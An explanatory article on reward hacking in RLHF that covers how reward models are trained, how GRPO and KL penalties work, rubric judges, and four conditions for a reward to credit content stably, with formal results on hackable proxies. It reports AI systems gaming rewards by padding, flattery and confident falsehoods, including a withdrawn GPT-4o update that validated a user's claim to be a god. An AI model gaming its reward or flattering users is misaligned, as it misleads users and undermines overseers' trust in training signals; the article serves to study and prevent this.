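# Reward hacking and the conditions under which a reward model credits good and bad content stably

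## Reward models and how a policy comes to exploit them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. By 2023, RLHF had become the main way to fine-tune large language models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat before release (Casper, Davies et al., 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

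The score is a proxy reward that stands in for the true reward, the actual quality of the response, which nobody can measure directly during training. The two agree much of the time. Where they disagree, training optimizes for the score, which can lead to reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward stays the same or falls. How far to trust a reward model therefore depends on which parts of a response affect its score and whether those parts make the response better.

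### From comparisons to a score

Developers start with a model trained on a very large corpus to predict text. They first fine-tune it on answers that people wrote as demonstrations, but good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is seldom one correct answer to imitate. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives this as the main reason for the next step, in which the fine-tuned model produces two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one.

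The running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's choices between model answers. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and suggested checking recent sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which has the more recent name but is also longer, uses full sentences and includes a caveat. The recorded choice does not separate these differences, so only the pattern of wins across many pairs can show which of them mattered.

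The reward model is usually a language model itself. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, explains, developers add a small layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of the response and outputs a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

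$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of 1 predicts that the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 predicts 95%. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a pair in which the person chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, the loss is

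$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all the pairs. If the chosen response leads by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the model is correspondingly larger.

Both formulas contain the scores only as a difference, and this has a consequence for what a score can mean. Take any reward model and add to every score an amount $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. For each pair,

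$$\big[r(x,y_w) + f(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + f(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l),$$

so the loss does not change, and no quantity of comparisons can settle what $f(x)$ should be. The reward model learns differences between responses to the same prompt. A score of 4 on a medical question and a score of 2 on a request for a poem do not mean that the medical answer is the better piece of work. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such a function of the prompt, and shows that equivalent reward functions yield the same preference probabilities. The size of the differences, on the other hand, is not free: doubling every score would turn a predicted 73% into 88%, and the loss would register the change.

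### Training the policy

With the reward model in place, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Each sampled response contributes $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to the penalty, so a response that the policy now produces ten times as often as the starting model did contributes $2.3\beta$, and one whose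 probability has not changed contributes nothing.

The penalty exists because the reward model is imperfect. The reward model was trained on responses from the starting model, and its scores are most reliable for similar responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives this as one reason for the penalty and gives another, which is to keep the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Liu and colleagues add that without the penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model without really improving.

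The objective has an exact solution, which makes plain what the penalty can and cannot do:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Here $Z(x)$ only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one, and any amount $f(x)$ added to all the scores for a prompt cancels against it. The best policy is the starting model with each response reweighted by its score. A lead of 1 multiplies the odds of one response against another by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Nothing in the formula refers to true quality. A lead that comes from a correct fact and a lead that comes from an error in the reward model have the same effect. (The same paper turns this formula round to train a policy on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model. The method, DPO, takes its name from the title.)

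Lambert describes the penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026, but many developers have dropped it where a program can check the answer. In *Lecture 10*, he lists GLM-5 and the Kimi series from K2 to K3 as recent Chinese models whose training recipes omit it. He says this is because mechanically checked rewards are much less prone to this kind of failure than learned reward models. In a recipe he helped develop for terminal-using agents, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the final version set $\beta$ to zero.

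A reward model can also steer output without any training. In best-of-n selection, the model generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. As Lambert stresses, this leaves the model unchanged, whereas the related method of rejection sampling fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring responses. A larger $n$ selects more strongly for high scores, including those the reward model gives by mistake. If one response in a hundred has a flaw that the reward model rates above everything else, the user sees that flaw 1% of the time with a single sample and 63% of the time with best-of-100.

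For training proper, a common choice is now group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced. The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains an additional model to estimate how well a response is likely to score. GRPO replaces that estimate with a comparison inside a group. The policy writes $G$ responses to the same prompt, and each one's advantage is

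$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If three responses score 1, 2 and 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so the advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It does not push the middle response either way, because its advantage is 0.

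*DeepSeekMath* remarks that this suits reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. The undetermined constant drops out, since scores of 11, 12 and 13 give the same three advantages. But scores of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 give them too, because dividing by the standard deviation turns even a tiny difference into a full-sized push, whether the difference reflects quality or noise. Lambert discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division, so the pushes for those last three scores would be −0.01, 0 and +0.01. This weakens the signal on hard questions where only one or two attempts succeed. In both versions every word of a response receives the same push, so a false sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with the true ones around it.

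### Rewards from rubrics and judges

A program can often check work in mathematics and programming mechanically, by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code. *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that open-ended questions in medicine or science allow no such check. For these, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet, together with a judge, a language model that decides whether or how far the response meets each one. They combine the verdicts into a single number, which GRPO treats like any other score. A model often writes the criteria too. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes the typical system as a rubric generator plus a judge. The judge need not be large. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training against a judge of 1.7 billion parameters raised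 a policy's score on science questions, itself measured by rubric, from 0.232 to 0.643, while an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts raised it to 0.594. Rubrics can also supplement a mechanical check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work on mathematics in which the rubric penalises spurious steps that a check on the final answer would miss.

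*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict what an AI agent will observe after it acts, using a reward designed to limit exploitation. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. The reward combines this rating with a rule-based check in a ratio of nine to one, and the paper reports that the check mitigates reward hacking. It also removes the model's reasoning before the judge sees the prediction, so that self-praise there cannot raise the score.

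### Reward hacking

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe reward hacking as maximising a proxy without fulfilling the intent of the task; a narrower formal definition, by Skalse and colleagues, requires that the expected true reward fall. A very small case is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose that people preferred thorough answers, that the thorough answers in the data were usually the long ones, and that the reward model has ended up adding a point for every sentence. A user asks for the capital of Australia, and the policy produces three answers:

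| Response | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra. | 1 | −1.22 |
| Canberra. It is a city in Australia. | 2 | 0 |
| Canberra. It is a city in Australia. Capitals are a fascinating subject. | 3 | +1.22 |

The first answer is as good as the others, but the update makes it rarer and makes the padded one more common. Some rounds later, the policy's answers are two, three and four sentences long. The two-sentence answer, which the earlier update made neither rarer nor more common, now scores lowest in its group, so it becomes rarer too.

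Padding can become dominant without the policy having any intention, goal of scoring well, or representation of the reward model. Random variation produced the first padded answer, and the update made it more likely because it had scored higher, regardless of why. Wang and colleagues argue that capable models can go further and learn to treat the evaluator as something to game.

The KL penalty also offers little protection here, because padding is ordinary prose that the starting model already writes occasionally. If 5% of the starting model's answers had padding, a policy that always pads would receive a penalty of about $3\beta$, or 0.3 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If padding adds one point to an answer's score, the average score rises by 0.95, which more than offsets the penalty.

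Real reward models make errors of this sort for at least two reasons. One is how the model fits the data, as with the sentence count. The other is the data itself, because people reward what they approve of. Casper and colleagues point out that a policy can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate highly. They cite a study by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. An error that raters do not notice does not hurt a response in the comparisons, and a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would not penalize it either.

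Lambert's *Lecture 9* lists the forms of reward hacking seen in early chat models: long, confident-sounding answers that help no more than short ones, stock phrases, needless apology, and flattery. It distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward keeps scoring well on new prompts, so a held-out test against the same reward model will not reveal the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on a reward derived from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to Lambert's summary of the company's account, that signal overpowered the other rewards. The offline benchmarks looked good and users in trial comparisons preferred the new version, though some expert testers said it felt off. The updated model validated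 almost anything users told it, including one user's claim to be both a god and a prophet, and OpenAI withdrew the update after three days.

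## What it means for a reward to credit content stably

A reward model that adds a point for every sentence is wrong about padding and may be right about everything else. To describe an error like that, one has to look at parts of a response instead of the whole. A content category is a kind of content that a response may contain, such as a correct fact, a false claim, flattery, padding or a warning. The credit that a reward model gives a piece of content $c$ is the difference $c$ makes to the score while the rest of the response stays fixed:

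$$\Delta_c r(x,y) = r(x,\; y \text{ with } c) - r(x,\; y \text{ without } c).$$

If an edit changes content instead of adding it, credit is the score after the edit minus the score before. Both scores are for the same prompt, so the term $f(x)$, which comparisons can't determine, cancels out.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) similarly treats reward learning as the estimation of causal effects. A causal effect is the difference between what happens with a treatment and what would have happened without it. A patient either takes a drug or does not, so only one of the two outcomes can be observed. A reward model, by contrast, can score a response both with and without a given attribute. But it is hard to write two versions that differ only in that attribute, since adding headings also makes an answer longer, and deleting a claim may make the next sentence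 unclear. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) treats a perfect rewrite, which changes one attribute and nothing else, as unattainable and uses a language model to write approximations.

### Four conditions

Write $r^*$ for the true reward. A reward credits content stably if it meets four conditions:

- Direction: content that makes a response better raises the score, and content that makes it worse lowers the score. ($\Delta_c r$ has the same sign as $\Delta_c r^*$.)
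- Indifference: changes that do not affect quality do not move the score. ($\Delta_c r = 0$ wherever $\Delta_c r^* = 0$.)
- Trade-off: good content makes up for bad content in the score at the same rate as in true quality. ($\Delta_c r / \Delta_d r = \Delta_c r^* / \Delta_d r^*$ for any two pieces of content $c$ and $d$ that affect quality.)
- Reach: the other three conditions hold on the responses that training will find, and not only on those collected beforehand.

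"Stable credit" is not a settled term. Researchers write about robustness, invariance, consistency and preference instability, usually with one or two of these conditions in mind. The list organizes requirements that the literature states separately. Srivastava and colleagues want a reward model to be sensitive to the attributes that determine quality and invariant to the rest, which corresponds to direction and indifference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines preference instability as a reversal in which people still prefer the same response after a change that preserves meaning, but the reward model switches to the other. Such a reversal is a failure of indifference large enough to change a ranking. Smaller failures can change both scores without changing the ranking.

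Casper and colleagues include both trade-off and reach in their list of problems. On trade-off, they note that a comparison records which answer a person preferred but not precisely how strongly. In their example, evaluators rate every type A action at 1. They rate 40% of type B actions at 10 and the rest at 0, because they overlook the value of those actions. Type A wins 60% of the comparisons, although type B has an average rating of 4, compared with 1 for type A. On reach, they note that a reward model tends to be inaccurate on content unlike its training data, which is the kind of content the policy will come to produce.

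The conditions overlap. If a reward met the trade-off condition for every possible change, with the right signs, it would be a scaled copy of the true reward plus some $f(x)$, so it would also meet the direction and indifference conditions. It is still useful to separate them because a real reward model can meet one and fail another.

### A painkiller answer

In an invented example, a user asks how much of a common painkiller an adult may take in a day. A correct, plain answer scores 1.0. Adding the false claim that doubling the maximum dose is safe when the pain is bad lowers the score to 0.2. The correct answer with headings and a reassuring tone scores 1.6, and adding the same false claim raises its score to 1.9. In this example, we assume that headings and tone do nothing for the quality of such a short answer.

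| | Without the false claim | With the false claim | Credit for the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Headings and reassuring tone | 1.6 | 1.9 | +0.3 |
| Credit for headings and tone | +0.6 | +1.7 | |

Direction holds for the plain answer but fails for the polished one, where a dangerous falsehood raises the score by 0.3. Indifference fails in both columns because headings and tone add 0.6 or 1.7 without making the answer more accurate. Trade-off fails because the polished answer with the dangerous dose scores 0.9 higher than the plain correct answer, although no amount of formatting can make up for a dangerous dose. Whether reach fails depends on which responses the developers had collected. If nearly all of them were plain, the developers would have found that the reward model correctly penalises the false claim and had no reason to look further.

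Suppose the policy writes all four versions in one GRPO group. Their advantages are −0.27 for the plain correct answer, −1.50 for the plain wrong one, +0.65 for the polished correct one and +1.12 for the polished wrong one. The update makes the plain correct answer less likely and most strongly reinforces the polished wrong answer, which is the most dangerous of the four.

Over many rounds the course of training can mislead an observer. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that have headings and a reassuring tone, and suppose that the policy makes the false claim equally often with and without them. The average credit for the false claim is then

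$$-0.8\,(1-p) + 0.3\,p,$$

which is negative until $p$ reaches about 73%. Up to that point training makes the false claim rarer, while headings and reassurance, which raise the score either way, spread. Past that point the false claim raises the average score, and if the policy still makes it now and then, training makes it more common. Anyone who watched only the early rounds would see errors falling.

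### When credit ought to change

The false claim's credit should not have changed with the formatting, but credit should sometimes change with the prompt. A refusal is right when someone asks for help poisoning a person, but useless when someone asks which houseplants are poisonous to cats. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples of responses that exploit a reward model. One of them, labelled overly cautious, declines to give advice on self-harm and then recommends exercise to cope with stress. Much of that might suit a person in crisis, so the label can only be a judgement about how the response fits its prompt.

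A warning about liver damage is necessary when a heavy drinker asks about paracetamol, but it is padding when someone asks how to spell "paracetamol" or when the response has already given the warning. Its value therefore depends on both the prompt and the rest of the response. Similarly, an insult that would ruin a reply to a customer may improve a villain's dialogue in a short story. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, for which the ideal level is higher in a summary than in creative writing, so the same cut can improve one and damage the other. They argue that the type of task usually changes what the features of a response are worth, rather than just adding a constant to the reward.

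Stability therefore has to mean that the credit for a piece of content changes only when its effect on true quality does. Content that affects quality equally in two contexts should get the same credit in both, and if it helps in one and harms in the other, its credit should change sign. The reward in the painkiller example fails this test because headings do not make a double dose any safer. Requiring the same credit in every context would be the wrong test, because a reward with a fixed bonus for refusing would pass it and still push the policy towards refusing harmless requests.

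### Causal invariance, and who decides what counts

Researchers state much of this requirement as causal invariance. They divide a response's attributes into causal ones, which determine its quality, and non-causal ones, which only tend to accompany quality in the data. The score should not respond to the non-causal ones. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mathematics, in which a solution that becomes longer but no better should keep the same score.

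Their formula for this makes the score statistically independent of the non-causal attributes, and taken literally it asks for too much. If correct solutions tend to be longer than incorrect ones, even a perfect reward will give long solutions higher scores on average. Srivastava and colleagues avoid the difficulty in the condition that they place on the true reward,

$$R^* \perp SP(A) \mid Q,\, C(A),$$

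where $Q$ is the prompt, $C(A)$ stands for the causal attributes of answer $A$, and $SP(A)$ for its spurious, or non-causal, ones. Among answers to the same prompt with the same causal attributes, the others carry no further information about the reward. In terms of credit, an edit that touches only non-causal attributes should earn exactly zero.

Independence can also be too weak a condition. Suppose headings raise the scores of half of all answers from 0 to 1 and lower the rest from 1 to 0. The scores have the same distribution with or without headings, so they are independent of headings, even though headings change every answer's score. Under the causal graph it assumes, *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore treats independence as necessary but not sufficient. It adds that learning an exactly invariant reward model requires counterfactual data, which would show how the same response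 fares when the attribute changes.

The case for relying on causal attributes depends on an assumption that Srivastava and colleagues call a stability property. Under this assumption, the link between causal attributes and true reward would stay the same if other people labelled the answers or another model wrote them, whereas correlations involving spurious attributes might change.

The weak point is that someone must decide which attributes are causal. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), which Yang and colleagues cite for the idea of invariance, informally defines a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". Srivastava and colleagues instead have a language model list the causal attributes. Their method needs no list of spurious attributes, which is an advantage because such a list could never be complete.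 But any mistake in the list of causal attributes passes into the reward.

Preference data alone may not show which content a reward model should credit. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics and prefer answers full of jargon. Their preferences don't show whether jargon helps a lay reader.

Whether an edit is neutral can be disputed, even when it looks neutral. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* adds a warning that the response may be harmful or misleading to a correct answer about the date the Declaration of Independence was signed, and adds an assurance of safety to an incorrect answer. The reward model then switches its preference to the incorrect answer. The paper counts both additions as leaving the content unchanged. But the warning is false, and a reader who believed it would be worse off, so some loss of score seems right. The clear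 error is that the penalty for the warning and the credit for the assurance together outweigh the correct date.

Causal invariance is still useful, because tests can start with edits where hardly anyone would dispute that the change matters, such as doubling a dose, or that it doesn't, such as replacing bullet points with dashes. But people do dispute whether attributes such as tone, length and caution matter, and a policy can change all of these without learning anything new about the subject.

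### Accuracy and calibration

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, the share of unseen pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. A reward model can be highly accurate and still credit content unstably, because the unseen pairs usually have the same correlations as the training pairs. If one held-out comparison in fifty paired the polished but wrong painkiller answer with a correct one, a reward model could reach 98% accuracy and still score the wrong answer higher every time.

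Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect on UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses for truthfulness and for following instructions. They simulated preferences that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They then trained a reward model on pairs in which the two ratings had a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 across the whole dataset. Accuracy was 67.8% on new pairs with the same correlation and 59.7% on pairs in which the correlation was negative.

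Accuracy also falls only slightly when some labels are wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The preferred response's average lead in reward over the rejected one determines how strongly the reward steers the policy. This lead halved when 16% of the pairs were swapped for an 86-million-parameter model, and when 33% were swapped for a 2-billion-parameter model.

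Calibration is a stricter standard. A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match people's choices, so that responses given a 73% chance of winning win 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the size of a credit then measures how reliably people choose one version over another, which may differ a good deal from how much better that version is. Suppose 95% of people choose the version of an answer without a spelling mistake, but only 60% choose the version without a wrong dose, because many do not notice the dose. A perfectly calibrated reward model gives a credit of 2.9 for correcting the spelling and 0.4 for correcting the dose, so it meets the direction condition but badly fails the trade-off condition.

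### Credit assignment and reward shaping

In reinforcement learning, the word credit has an older use in temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which of a policy's steps brought about the final outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it from January 2024 onwards. An agent may take dozens of turns and receive one reward at the end. If a wrong tool call in the third turn ruins the task, GRPO penalises the correct steps after it as much as the wrong call. Methods for this problem usually take the final reward as given and divide it among the steps, whereas stable credit concerns whether that reward was right.

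The two can differ completely, as the painkiller example shows when scored with the method in *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The method divides a reward model's score among the phrases or sentences of a response by Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could be added. Starting from the plain correct answer, the false claim receives the average of −0.8 and +0.3, which is −0.25, and headings and tone receive the average of +0.6 and +1.7, which is +1.15. These sum to 0.9, the polished wrong answer's lead over the plain correct one. The policy gets a more detailed signal, but the wrong answer still scores highest. Cao and colleagues prove that their method never changes which policy is optimal, which is useful if the reward model is right but doesn't correct a model that is wrong. The average of −0.25 also hides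 the fact that the false claim lowers the score when added before the headings and tone but raises it when added after them.

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning. Careless shaping changes what the policy learns to do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper of the same name, describes a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and gains 100 on reaching the goal. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, one step forward and one step back earn $2 - 1 = 1$ point, so the cyclist scores more by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

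In that paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell proved which bonuses are safe. Give each state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and let the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ be

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. A bonus of this form never changes the optimal policy. The cyclist now loses 3 points for each step back, so the round trip costs 2 points, as it did before the shaping. They also proved that any other added bonus may change the optimal policy, unless one assumes more about the task.

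For text the result takes a simple form. Training on text usually sets $\gamma$ to 1, and the definition in Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, sets the potential of a final state to zero. Over a response of $T$ words, which passes from the prompt $s_0 = x$ to the finished text $s_T$, the bonuses telescope:

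$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(x).$$

The total depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison, as $f(x)$ does. Potential-based shaping therefore leaves every credit unchanged, including the wrong ones. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses the theorem to spread a reward model's score over the words of a response. The theorem guarantees that the best policy for the spread-out reward is also the best for the original score, but that score may not track quality.

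A reward that gives a point for every sentence is not potential-based, because its total grows with the length of the response. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards that language models write for other agents, warns more generally that a bonus at every step can favour longer runs or delay the end of the task.

### Whether people's preferences are stable enough to match

All four conditions presuppose that a true reward exists, but people's preferences may be too inconsistent to define one. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% among annotators and between annotators and researchers, and add that preferences depend on context and change over time.

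Wu asked fifty people to choose the better of two responses and then explain their choice while looking at the response they had picked. In a fifth of the trials, Wu showed them the rejected response instead. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Wu concludes that people construct their preferences while giving them, rather than simply reporting preferences they already hold.

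The experiment is stronger evidence about how participants remembered their choices than about the choices themselves. Participants could no longer see the two responses side by side, and the page indicated which one was theirs. A person may choose for a good reason and still miss a switch a moment later. The study's more worrying result is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, when chance would have given 50%.

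Inconsistent labels also don't produce a neutral reward model. When Wu swapped half of the labels, so that they carried no information, the scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with length, compared with 0.16 in the original data. When people's choices give no guidance, the model relies on surface features, so indifference fails.

How far the objection applies depends on the content. The safe dose of a painkiller is a pharmacological fact, and the reward can match it even if some annotators get it wrong. For tone, humour and length, there may be no fact beyond what people like. Casper and colleagues consider it a fundamental limitation that a single reward cannot represent a diverse society, and point out that when preferences differ, the majority wins. A developer has to choose whose preferences, or which written standard, the reward should follow. The four conditions are well defined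 relative to that choice, but do not help the developer make it.

Averaging preferences over all users is also a choice, and it can mislead. If half the users strongly want a feature and the other half strongly dislike it, comparisons split evenly and the feature earns zero credit, the same as if nobody cared. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose estimating preferences separately for users with different objectives, which gives the reward a definite target for each group. Their experiments used labels for these objectives, but they acknowledge that nobody observes the objectives directly in ordinary use.

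## Why crediting content in the right direction is not enough

Suppose that the developer has settled on a true reward, and that the reward model meets the direction condition everywhere, so that each correct fact raises the score and each false claim lowers it. Training can still make the responses worse. Let $g$ be the number of good items in a response, such as correct facts, and $b$ the number of bad ones, such as false claims. In an invented case, the true reward and the proxy are

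$$r^* = g - 2b, \qquad r = g - 0.5\,b.$$

Suppose the true reward and the proxy both add 1 for each correct fact, but the true reward subtracts 2 for each false claim while the proxy subtracts only 0.5. A response with two correct facts and no false claims scores 2 on both. If the policy adds three correct facts and two false claims, the true reward falls to $5 - 4 = 1$ and the proxy rises to $5 - 1 = 4$. The proxy has the right sign for both kinds of content, and the indifference condition also holds if the responses contain nothing else. Only the trade-off condition fails, because the proxy penalizes false claims too little relative to the credit it gives correct facts.

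Any addition with between 0.5 and 2 correct facts per false claim has the same effect. A harsher penalty is not necessarily safer. With a proxy of $g - 4b$, deleting three correct facts to remove one false claim raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1, so a policy trained on that score may leave out too much.

Only weights in the same ratio as the true ones escape, if the policy can vary $g$ and $b$ freely. To see why, write the weights as vectors, $w = (1, -0.5)$ for the proxy and $w^* = (1, -2)$ for the true reward, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Now consider the change $d = w/|w| - w^*/|w^*|$. Its effects on the two rewards are

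$$w \cdot d = |w|\,(1 - \cos\theta), \qquad w^* \cdot d = -|w^*|\,(1 - \cos\theta).$$

Unless $\theta$ is zero, this change raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Here $d$ points along $(1, 1)$, so the change adds one false claim with each correct fact. Each such pair adds 0.5 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from the true reward. The argument holds for any number of content categories, as long as both rewards are weighted sums.

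### Hackable and unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a general definition of this kind of failure. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_{r^*}(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_r(\pi) < J_r(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{r^*}(\pi) > J_{r^*}(\pi').$$

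A proxy reward is unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Two policies that tie on either reward do not make the proxy hackable. But a single pair in which one policy has a higher expected proxy reward and a lower expected true reward than the other is enough, even if training would never move between them. Skalse and colleagues defend this cautious definition by arguing that researchers poorly understand how optimisation proceeds in deep reinforcement learning.

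A proxy is trivial if it gives every policy the same average reward, which makes it unhackable but useless. Two rewards are equivalent if they put all policies in the same order. The question is whether a proxy can fall between trivial and equivalent to the true reward, such as one that is simpler than the true reward but still safe to optimize.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. If the proxy leaves out the kitchen and gives 1 for each of the other rooms, changing which rooms are cleaned can never raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom, it gives 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the true rewards are 1 and 2. Roughly, a proxy can omit terms without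 causing this problem if the omitted terms together matter no more than any single term it keeps.

Ignoring differences of degree can cause the same problem. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy scores the attic and bedroom together at 2 and the kitchen at 1, although their true values are 2.5 and 3.

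The safe cases are safe only if each policy fixes which rooms the robot cleans. Suppose instead that the robot can clean a room with some probability, and that the proxy omits only the kitchen. Cleaning only the attic, with a probability of 60%, averages 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen, with certainty, scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher, so it is hackable.

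### Why linearity rules out a rough copy

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this. If a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on the policy set must be equivalent on it. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy that a small enough change to that policy's action probabilities can produce.

The reason is that an average is linear in the probabilities. For one prompt,

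$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

Suppose a user asks a hard question, and the policy can respond with the right answer, "I don't know," or a wrong answer.

| Response | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Admission of ignorance | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks all three correctly, so it would have perfect accuracy on comparisons between them. A policy that always admits ignorance gets a proxy reward of 0.4 and a true reward of 0.8, while a policy that guesses and is right half the time averages 0.5 on both. Switching from admission to guessing therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

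Skalse and colleagues use mixtures of this kind to prove the result for policies that can choose at the outset which of two strategies to follow. Mixing the best policy with the worst can produce any average reward between theirs. Suppose a third policy scores the same as a mixture with 40% of the best policy on the proxy and one with 80% on the true reward, as the admission does. A 60% mixture then scores higher than the third policy on the proxy but lower on the true reward. To prevent this, every policy must match the same mixture on both rewards, which means both rewards rank the policies in the same order. A language model can represent such mixtures because its probabilities for the next word depend on all the text so far.

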